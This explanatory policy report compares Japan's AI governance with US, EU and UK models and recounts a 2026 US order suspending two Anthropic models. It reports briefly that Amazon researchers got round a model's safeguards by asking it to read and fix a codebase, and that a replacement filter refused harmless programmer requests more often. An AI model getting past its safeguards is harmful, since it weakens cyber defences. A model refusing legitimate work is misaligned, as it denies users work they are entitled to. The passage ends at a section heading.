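# How Japan balances the US, EU and UK approaches to AI governance

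## What are the American, European and British models, and where does Japan stand among them?

Japan governs artificial intelligence through laws, guidelines and institutions meant to promote the technology and limit its harms. The central law is the AI Promotion Act of May 2025, a short act that commits the state to encouraging AI and lets it investigate misuse and advise companies, but sets no penalties. Voluntary guidelines for business add detail, and a public institute works on safety testing. Principles that Japan negotiated with the other G7 countries in 2023 link these domestic rules to international AI governance.

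The United States is Japan's military ally and home to the companies that build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The European Union is a large export market with a binding AI law. The United Kingdom has no comparable market or industry, but its government runs a laboratory with long experience in testing frontier models. Japan has to deal with all three, and they disagree about how far a government should go in telling AI developers what to do. They differ in who sets the rules, whether the rules are binding, who tests frontier models, and what happens to a company that refuses to cooperate.

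### The three foreign models

The United States has no general federal AI law, and the president sets federal policy by executive order. The order most relevant to frontier models is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing or clearance. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models fall under the order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the Biden-era AI Safety Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers. A developer that declines to take part breaks no federal rule. The Congressional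 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps if major companies stay out.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that all five major American developers had signed up for voluntary government testing, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, developers frequently hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that evaluators can measure a model's underlying capabilities. That is deep access for a voluntary scheme, but CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and it had been renamed CAISSI by the time of CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* in October 2026. The Federation of American Scientists'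 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides who meets it, with no outside check. Washington also has ways to penalise or compel developers. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the developer refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the administration later made the company suspend access to a frontier model.

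Binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, which FPF's *California’s SB 53* describes as the first state statute aimed at frontier AI safety, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. A developer that fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. New York's RAISE Act will impose comparable duties from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Both laws require companies to disclose how they manage danger and to follow the practices they disclose.

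The White House wants to end much of this state regulation. Its March 2026 legislative framework, which the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) summarises, would bar states from regulating AI development. Congress had passed no such law by the end of November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported, and one sponsor of the leading House bill now wants it to leave stricter state rules in place. The American model therefore has two layers, one voluntary and one binding, and the boundary between them is still in dispute.

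The European Union adopted a single statute, the EU AI Act, in 2024, and it applies directly in all 27 member states. According to *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, the Act bans a few uses outright, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, sets lighter transparency duties for some other uses, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them for serious risks, but the European Commission can also run its own evaluation under Article 92 and demand access to the model to do so. A company that refuses faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For banned uses, the maximum is 7% or €35 million. European lawmakers postponed most of the high-risk duties in July 2026 but kept the principle that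 the rules are binding.

Britain has no general AI law. Since a 2023 government white paper, existing regulators have applied a common set of principles within their own fields, using powers they already hold in areas such as data protection, medicines and finance. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, sets the country apart. It grew out of a taskforce that ministers launched in 2023 with £100 million, a very large sum at the time for such a body. UK AISI tests frontier models, often before release, with the developers' consent. Microsoft, for instance, announced an agreement with the institute alongside its American one in May 2026. Developers face no penalty for refusing, so the institute's influence comes from the quality of its work and from companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

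The American and British governments thus both get access by asking for it, but the American government has more leverage. The companies are on its soil, it buys from them, and it has shown that it can restrict their products. The British government has skilled staff and a good reputation, but would have little other leverage if the companies lost interest. Only the EU can fine a company for withholding a frontier model from the testers. None of the three arrangements gives Japanese officials a right to see a model.

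### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan turned to AI legislation late, after its ministries had issued guidelines since 2017. In February 2024, when the EU was finishing its AI statute and President Biden's executive order on AI safety was in force, a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have made developers of advanced AI notify the government and report to it. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the motive as mainly defensive, since the party wanted to avoid criticism that Japan lacked adequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and the bill that the cabinet sent to the Diet, Japan's parliament, the following month contained no notification duty, reporting duty or fines. The Diet passed it on May 28, 2025. Most of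 it took effect on June 4 and the rest on September 1.

The result is what Japanese lawyers call a basic law, which states principles, assigns responsibilities and requires the government to make a plan. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law firm's guide to the country's AI rules, counts only one of the 28 articles, Article 7, as setting a standard of conduct for companies. In the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), companies that develop, provide or use AI are to "endeavor" under that article to use it actively to raise efficiency and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments adopt. FPF describes the second duty as one to "endeavor to cooperate", but it worked from a machine translation, and the official text and One Asia's reading of the Japanese both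 support the stronger version. The difference has some practical weight, because a company that ignores a ministry's inquiry breaches a legal duty, even though the Act sets no penalty for doing so.

Article 16 directs the state to gather information on AI at home and abroad and to analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed citizens' rights. Based on its findings, the state is to give companies guidance, advice and information, or "take other necessary measures". One Asia points out that the article imposes duties on the government rather than giving it discretion, so an energetic ministry could use it extensively. Press reports, which both One Asia and FPF relay, suggest that officials might publish the names of companies in serious cases. The Act doesn't mention naming companies, so the practice would have to rest on those "other necessary measures". Article 16 also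 gives no one the power to enter premises, seize documents or order a developer to hand over a model. Lawmakers were wary even of what it does allow, and a lower-house committee attached a resolution asking the government not to demand excessive work or disclosure from companies under investigation.

The government interprets the law as covering foreign companies too. The Act has no clause on whether it applies outside Japan, but the minister in charge told the Diet in April 2025 that it applies to overseas firms doing business with people in Japan, and a later government guideline repeats this. On paper, an American developer with Japanese customers therefore has the same duty to cooperate as a company in Osaka.

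Article 2 of the supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the Act is working, taking account of international trends in AI policy, and to act on the results if necessary. The same committee resolution also asked ministers to consider regulation graded by risk if existing rules could not handle new dangers. The government therefore has a way to tighten the law, partly in response to developments abroad. According to One Asia Lawyers, the cabinet committed in July 2026 to keeping its AI rules, including this Act, under constant review.

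The Act created the AI Strategy Headquarters to run all this. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and all other ministers are members. It drafts the AI Basic Plan, the government's programme for AI, which the cabinet first adopted in December 2025, revised in July 2026 and will keep revising every year for the time being. Article 25 lets the Headquarters request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public agencies. It can only ask anyone else, including private developers, for cooperation, and only when it finds a particular need.

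### Guidelines, a safety institute and the Hiroshima AI Process

Most of what Japanese companies would consider AI rules is outside the Act, in soft law, which is guidance that the state publishes but cannot enforce, unlike hard law, which creates enforceable legal duties. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in keeping with the spirit of international norms. The Headquarters issued them on December 19, 2025, asking companies, among other things, to involve senior management in monitoring AI, to explain within reason where training data came from, and to develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated material.

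The AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries published in April 2024, are older and more practical. The latest version, of March 2026, adds the risks of AI agents and of AI in physical machines. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) notes that the guidelines drew on the US standards agency's risk management framework, British guidance for secure AI development and the EU AI Act. Japan can easily borrow from all three while compliance is voluntary, but it faces harder choices when it wants to make one of the borrowed ideas mandatory.

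The government's technical body is the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which develops evaluation methods and publishes guidance on AI safety. The government announced it in December 2023, a month after Britain and the United States announced their own institutes. It opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The AI Promotion Act does not mention J-AISI, and the institute has no legal power to make a developer submit a model.

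The Hiroshima AI Process is Japan's main contribution to international AI governance. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched it at the G7 summit that Japan hosted in May 2023. By December the G7 had agreed on guiding principles for everyone involved in AI and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. The code's measures include identifying and reducing risks, adopting risk management policies and investing in security. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a scheme in which organisations publish reports on how they follow the code. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, including seven Japanese companies, and 24 had done so by December 2025. Governments outside the G7 can join a Friends Group, which had 58 member countries and regions by October 2025.

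Dozens of governments have endorsed the Hiroshima principles, but only two dozen organisations have reported how they apply them, and nobody can penalise a false or empty report. Japan has nonetheless made the Hiroshima text, which it helped to negotiate, a standard for its domestic guidance. The December 2025 guidelines cite the process as a source, and the Diet's committees asked the government to accept Hiroshima reports in place of domestic ones where possible, so that companies need not report the same information twice.

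### Why a law without penalties was expected to work

The government thought Japan used too little AI. The Prime Minister's Office's one-page summary of Japan's AI law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, says the law was needed because the country lagged in developing and using AI and much of the public felt uneasy about the technology. Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Japan’s unusual approach to AI policy* cites a government survey in which 23.7% of Japanese companies planned to use AI proactively, compared with 39.2% in the United States and 48.5% in China. With the workforce shrinking, officials worried more about companies too cautious to try AI than about companies that used it recklessly.

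Kyoko Yoshinaga, a law and policy scholar at Keio University, has made the fullest case that guidance would be enough. She argues that Japanese companies tend to follow government guidelines without a legal obligation because they expect that defying them would damage their reputation, lose them official support, or lead to a stricter law later. Large firms also sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which commits them to the outcome before publication. She told Transformer that hard law from the outset would have stopped companies from innovating at all, because mistakes bring shame in Japanese culture. Existing laws can still be used against actual harm, such as defamation law against a deepfake, and public anger can bring results faster than the law. Transformer mentions one case in which a backlash forced the withdrawal of a student's app that claimed to detect autism from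 photographs.

Yoshinaga helped write the business guidelines she defends, so she knows the system from the inside. Her account of how large Japanese firms behave is plausible, and CSIS offers much the same explanation. But she gives no compliance figures. Her evidence is that many technology companies already followed the earlier guidelines, and those are the firms most likely to comply. She also grants that the model depends on trust, and that the government may need stronger measures if voluntary compliance falls short.

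The CSIS paper raises more concrete doubts. Guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized companies, and malicious actors ignore them. The state is also short of people who can judge whether a company's assurances are reliable. Only the communications and economy ministries have real AI expertise, and theirs is limited, while the Cabinet Office, which coordinates national strategy, depends on officials on short transfers. Lifetime employment in the civil service makes it hard to bring in specialists. A system that relies on advice needs advisers who know at least as much as the companies they advise, which is hard to achieve with frontier models.

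Another difficulty is that the argument from culture is about Japanese companies, a limitation that matters more for frontier AI than for anything else the Act covers. Nearly all developers of frontier models are American. Their executives rarely sit on Tokyo commissions, and a rebuke from a Japanese ministry is unlikely to trouble their investors much. Yoshinaga replies that foreign firms that disregard guidelines could face restrictions on their operations or closer oversight. But the Act as passed provides no power to impose such restrictions, so the threat would have to come from some other law or a future one. Transformer's article suggests a gentler mechanism, in which companies that want the Japanese market will have to respect Japanese expectations. That may hold for products and customer service, but it is much less certain that it would get J-AISI early access to an unreleased model.

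### Interoperability and hedging

Japanese officials call their aim abroad interoperability, an arrangement in which national rules stay different but a company can meet several of them with the same work, as when one risk report satisfies two governments. CSIS explains that this suits Japan because the country cannot set standards through market dominance, as the United States can, or push its own rules through international standardisation, as the EU can. Japan therefore tries to secure agreement on a common core and leaves the rest to each government. CSIS also credits Japan with a "relatively neutral position" among the G7 countries, which makes it a useful go-between.

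Interoperability makes it easier to deal with several partners, but it does not protect a country against losing one of them. International relations scholars use the term hedging for keeping useful ties with several powers so that no single partner's change of course leaves a state exposed. Much of the literature grew out of studies of Southeast Asia, where governments faced a rising China and were unsure how long the United States would stay. Evelyn Goh, in *Meeting the China Challenge* (2005), described hedging as the strategy of states that cannot settle on opposing a great power, siding with it or staying neutral. They cultivate a middle position to avoid choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other. Cheng-Chwee Kuik, in *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), focused on risk. He argued that a hedging state pursues several policies whose effects counteract one another because the stakes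 are high and the future is unclear. Malaysia and Singapore, his cases, built up trade and diplomacy with China and kept their security links with the United States as insurance.

Kuik's definition requires more than having many partners. An investor who owns shares in five airlines has little protection against a jump in fuel prices, and a government whose partners all rely on a single supplier can be similarly exposed. Together, the two scholars suggest two tests for Japan's AI policy. The first is whether Japan keeps several options open, with working ties to Washington, Brussels and London and no veto for any of them over the others. The second is whether those options would help if one partner cut off access, changed its rules or lost interest. Meetings and memoranda can be enough to pass the first test, but the second depends on what Japanese officials could actually do immediately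 after a partner failed.

Some scholars use "hedging" only for states that leave their alignment in doubt. That definition excludes Japan, a treaty ally that hosts American troops and plainly sides with the United States in defence. AI governance is a narrower field, in which an ally can still follow European rules, use British test methods or decline an American request. The term makes sense there as a description of what Japan does, whether or not it planned to hedge. Japan could end up hedging without intending to, or could pursue interoperability for years and still have no hedge.

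Japan's 2025 system does not resemble any single model across the four features. Like the EU, Japan has a national AI statute, but the statute has about as much force against a company as an American executive order. Japan also has a public institute like Britain's, but it lacks comparable access to AI models.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Japan (Act as passed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
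| **Who sets the rules** | The president, by executive order; state legislatures | European Parliament and member states | Existing regulators, each in its own field | The Diet; the cabinet-level AI Strategy Headquarters and ministries issue guidelines |
| **Do they bind?** | Federal testing policy: no. State laws: yes | Yes | No general AI law; ordinary law applies | A duty to cooperate, without penalties; the guidelines do not bind |
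| **Who tests frontier models** | CAISI and the National Security Agency, with developers' consent | Developers; the Commission can run its own evaluations | UK AISI, with developers' consent | J-AISI develops methods but cannot demand a model |
| **If a company refuses** | No federal penalty for declining tests; up to $1 million per violation of California's disclosure law | Fines of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million for withholding a general-purpose model | No penalty for declining tests | Guidance and advice, perhaps public naming |

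## What does Japan's oversight of frontier AI depend on the United States for?

An official in Tokyo who wants to judge whether a new frontier model could break into a Japanese bank's systems needs either the model itself or a reliable account from someone who has tested it. Both usually come from the United States. Japan depends on the United States for access to the models, technical information about them, a partner institute (CAISI), and a military alliance that makes open disagreement with Washington risky. Only the alliance rests on a treaty, which is not about AI.

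### The four dependencies

Japanese ministries, banks and companies get American frontier models on two sets of terms. Anyone can buy the general products, either by subscription or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. For restricted models, such as those with unusual hacking ability, the developer chooses the users. Ordinary customers have a contract that gives them some protection against the company, while restricted access depends on the company's goodwill and, since the spring of 2026, increasingly on the US government's. Customers in both groups normally don't hold a copy of the model, so the developer can cut off their access from the United States.

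Technical information matters more to an overseer than to an ordinary user, including what a model can do with its safeguards removed, how testers got round those safeguards, and what the developer changed afterwards. Developers publish some of this and share more with the government bodies that test by agreement, chiefly CAISI and UK AISI. The AI Promotion Act's duty to cooperate carries no penalty, and a company that has shared findings with American security agencies may not be free to share them with Japan. Japan therefore relies on goodwill for most of what it learns beyond what developers publish.

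In October 2025, Japan and the United States signed a memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which provides for a closer partnership between J-AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, including work on measurement methods and standards for AI. The memorandum isn't legally binding, and it doesn't give J-AISI a right to access models or CAISI's test reports. Because CAISI has no permanent basis in law, an American administration could close or redirect it without asking Congress.

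The security treaty of 1960 commits the United States to act if anyone attacks territory under Japan's administration. The treaty affects AI policy indirectly, because a government that relies on American forces to deter China and North Korea has good reason to raise complaints about software in private. AI and trade also involve some of the same officials. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department housed CAISI and administers export controls, helped negotiate Japan's tariff deal in 2025. It is hard to measure how much this dependence restrains Japan, because most of the evidence would be things that Japanese officials decided not to say.

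### How the American position moved

Japan set up its safety institute as a counterpart to an American one that has since changed its name and mission. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Days later his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release.

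President Trump kept the institute when he revoked Biden's order. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it CAISI and told it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also made it the industry's main contact in government and asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That last task is awkward for Japan, which might later want to write the kind of rules that CAISI, J-AISI's scientific partner, has been told to resist.

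The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 confirmed CAISI's role in testing frontier models for national security risks. It also promised to export complete packages of American AI to allies, from chips to applications, and pressed them to match American export controls. The plan gave allies little reason to worry about losing access to American models. The administration seemed much more concerned that they might buy Chinese technology.

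The Trump administration's confidence in leaving developers alone weakened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House drafted an order on early government access to such models and invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly called off the event (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable changes. The signed order cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30, after some in the industry had pushed for 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted.

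The signed order still strongly favoured voluntary cooperation and disclaimed any licensing power. Its opening section, as printed in the Federal Register, credits American leadership in AI to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Federal agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary scheme, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

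Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. The department withdrew the requirement before the end of the month. By October the testing agency's officials were due to move to the White House. Throughout, American officials continued and expanded their testing of models with the developers' consent. A foreign partner could count on the testing to continue but could not predict how Washington would use the results.

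### Japan's pursuit of Mythos

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it first gave the model to about 50 organisations, including large American technology companies, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Japanese banks were not in that first group. Attackers could eventually get similarly powerful tools while the banks had nothing comparable for testing their defences.

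The Japanese government treated this first as a problem for the financial system. The Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises the banks, convened a public-private working group. Representatives of the three "megabanks", MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank, attended its meeting on May 14. The next day Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, met Masaaki Taira, who chairs the ruling party's cybersecurity headquarters. According to Taira, as reported in Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* (2026), Sellitto said the company hoped to cooperate fully with Japan's measures against cyberattacks.

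US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama on May 12 that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get access to Mythos within two weeks, according to her account in Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). While they waited, the FSA asked financial institutions on May 22 to put top managers in charge of the matter and treat it as a company-wide issue. It also asked them to consider shutting down their own systems if thorough precautions could not stop an attack, which The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI* describes as one of several short-term countermeasures. A shutdown is a drastic measure because it would cause customers some of the same disruption as an attack.

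Japan got access to Mythos about a week after Bessent's deadline. On June 2 Anthropic announced that it had given access to another 150 or so organisations in more than 15 countries, and Katayama said these included the Japanese government and several financial institutions. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) quotes her as saying she was "very grateful". According to Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*, OpenAI had already given major Japanese banks GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that officials regarded as similar. In the same report Hisashi Matsumoto, the cybersecurity minister, called it a significant step that "the door opened".

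The opportunity came from the American side, through a conversation between finance ministers. Katayama is also the minister responsible for the FSA, so she could speak for the banks and bargain with Bessent at once, which probably helped. But the arrangement was about using a model to protect banks, and it did not enable J-AISI to examine the model itself. The technical partnership in the 2025 memorandum played no visible part in it.

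### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two successors built on the same model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that diverted requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and the copying of models to a weaker system. More than 95% of ordinary use did not trigger the safeguards, so paying customers in Japan briefly had something close to Anthropic's strongest model.

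Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか* (Nitta and Tanabe, Daiwa Institute of Research, 2026) uses American press reports to reconstruct what happened next. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent and others about his concern on June 11. The next day officials asked Anthropic to take the models down within 90 minutes. The company tried to negotiate, and a few hours later it received a letter from Lutnick.

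Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could export either model or give any foreign person access to it. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

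Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald on his letter, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Japan, a US treaty ally, was not part of that concern but lost access because Lutnick applied the licence requirement to foreigners from every country.

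Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the step startled lawyers. Lutnick cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department inform a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The regulations tie the second power to particular countries, and the department had never used it to impose a worldwide requirement. Both powers apply to exports, but an API customer receives answers without receiving the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over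 remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Legal weakness of this kind does little to protect foreign users, because the order took effect at once, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied the same day. A court ruling against the order months later would not have restored a Japanese bank's access to the model in June.

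Anthropic complied with the directive but objected publicly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had seen evidence of only a narrow bypass, which involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch with the US government, UK AISI and private groups, none of which had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. The company argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

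Anthropic later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's findings, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials disclosed too little for outsiders to check it fully. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company within two days. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before approving its release. If so, a developer could pass the American tests and still lose its foreign customers three days later.

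### Tokyo asks for an explanation

Over the weekend Katayama wrote on X that the rights of the Japanese government and certain banks to use the technology had not changed. She attributed those rights to an arrangement between her ministry and the US Treasury. Swissinfo's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* calls it an agreement, while a reporter at her next press conference called it an understanding. "Understanding" seems the safer word, because the arrangement began as one minister's promise about a private company's product.

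The June 16 press conference is the best evidence of what Japan lacked. Four days after the order, Katayama said Tokyo had "not yet received a precise and official explanation" from Washington. In the transcript, the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she seems less troubled by losing the models than by the three days when the whole world could use them. She worried that their release might have increased the danger to banks. American officials had given her no definitive assessment, so she proposed to assume the worst and speed up testing.

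Katayama also said that an unnamed "Company A", clearly Anthropic, had suspended its product because its safeguards were not yet complete. But Anthropic said it had suspended the product because the government ordered it to, and that it considered the safeguards its strongest ever. Katayama may have been choosing the version least embarrassing to Washington, or she may have had little other information. In either case, Japan's chief financial regulator could not tell the public whether a serious new threat existed, because the people who knew were in Washington and San Francisco.

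She asked only that the United States, as the party concerned, explain itself. If it controlled what information went out, she said, it would be "sufficient for us to be treated on a most-favored basis", meaning no worse than any other country. She did not challenge the American right to impose the order, but pointed to "Company B", evidently OpenAI, which was testing with Japanese institutions under a limited release, and to a project by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank to develop defensive AI.

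### The G7 at Evian

When G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France from June 15 to 17, the order dominated their discussion of AI. They talked about a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. In their joint statement, which was more cautious, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

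President Emmanuel Macron of France, the host, stated the concern that Katayama had left unsaid. He warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment, so wider access was in Washington's own interest. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more diplomatic. She praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and argued that both sides gained if Europe used the best models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told the leaders over lunch: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine".

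Macron spoke more bluntly than Katayama, which fits the view that the US alliance discourages open dissent in Japan but is weak evidence for it. France has its own nuclear deterrent and a domestic AI developer, Mistral, so it is freer to be blunt. But Katayama was speaking as finance minister about a process that, as far as she knew, still gave Japanese banks what they needed. A government with working access has reason to avoid public criticism whether or not it hosts American troops.

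No scheme came out of the summit. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that Washington also refused a separate exemption that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had sought in person. The article confuses Mythos 5 with the earlier Mythos Preview, so its other details may be unreliable. If the refusal happened as described, it is bad news for Japan, because British users gained nothing from their institute's help in testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, a much closer technical relationship than J-AISI could offer. Clubic adds that Washington would define trusted-partner status and could revoke it unilaterally.

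### How access returned

American organisations got access first. On June 26 Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) put the number of companies and institutions at more than 100. For a few days, the Japanese government could not use Mythos 5, although a Japanese engineer employed by one of these American companies could.

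Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. According to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, he wrote that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but refused harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong.

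Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company promised the US government. Anthropic would give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It would also alert officials quickly to serious bypasses of those safeguards, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It made no matching promise to any US ally, though it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination. The settlement restored Japan's access to Fable 5 but widened the gap between what the US and Japanese governments know about the models.

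Mythos 5 remained a special case. On June 30, after the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, both domestic and foreign. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, but it didn't say which foreign partners that included. Officials evidently kept some influence over who got access, even without a formal order.

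| Model | Who could use it before June 12 | Effect of the order | How access returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | About 200 organisations in some 15 countries, with Japan's government and some banks among them | None, by Anthropic's account; Katayama reported no change for Japan | No return needed |
| **Claude Fable 5** | Paying customers, from June 9 | Off for everyone | Worldwide from July 1 |
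| **Claude Mythos 5** | A small number of Glasswing partners, from June 9 | Off for everyone | Selected US organisations from June 26; other partners in coordination with US officials |

### What Japanese banks and firms lost

The direct losses were small because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short for many companies to build anything important on it. Nitta and Tanabe, writing on June 17, say that Japan's large banks had been securing and testing Mythos Preview and now had to rethink business processes they were introducing. Their account is hard to reconcile with Katayama's assurance, or with Anthropic's statement that all its other models were unaffected. The banks may have been planning to move to Mythos 5, or may have paused until they understood the order. The evidence better supports the account in which Mythos Preview kept working, but that means Japanese banks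 kept the older model because Lutnick's order happened not to cover it.

The interruption mattered mainly as a warning. Nitta and Tanabe advise Japanese companies to cover a political cut-off in their business continuity plans, as well as the usual technical failures. They suggest using models from several suppliers, preparing a procedure for switching between them, and running models on the company's own machines for confidential work. They also question the government's priorities. The AI Basic Plan of December 2025 called for stronger domestic foundation models, but its concrete measures focused more on robots and manufacturing data. They argue that, with access to American models now in doubt, Japan may have to reconsider whether to build or secure its own frontier models. That question was open when the cabinet revised the plan in July.

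They thought the order would most likely remain a one-off, caused by a security scare and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. They also sketched a second possibility, in which officials would start to control who could use other companies' most capable models, and a third, in which Washington would write systematic export rules. Within ten days there were signs of the second. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a preview for partners that the administration had approved. OpenAI had no public feud with the Pentagon that could explain the restriction, and Katayama had turned to it as a supplier when Anthropic's models became unavailable. A Japanese bank that replaces Anthropic with OpenAI is protected if Anthropic fails, but the Commerce Department has authority over both companies.

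## How does Japan stay compatible with the EU AI Act without copying it?

In AI policy, Europe matters to Japan mainly as a market. Japanese companies sell software, machines and services to Europeans, and the EU AI Act applies to many of those sales. Japanese policymakers at first considered a similar law. They decided against it after businesses and government leaders raised concerns that it might stifle innovation, according to *Japan's New AI Act*, a comparison of the Japanese and EU laws by the law firm Bird & Bird. Japan kept its own rules light and tried to make them interoperable with the EU's.

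### How the Act reaches companies in Japan

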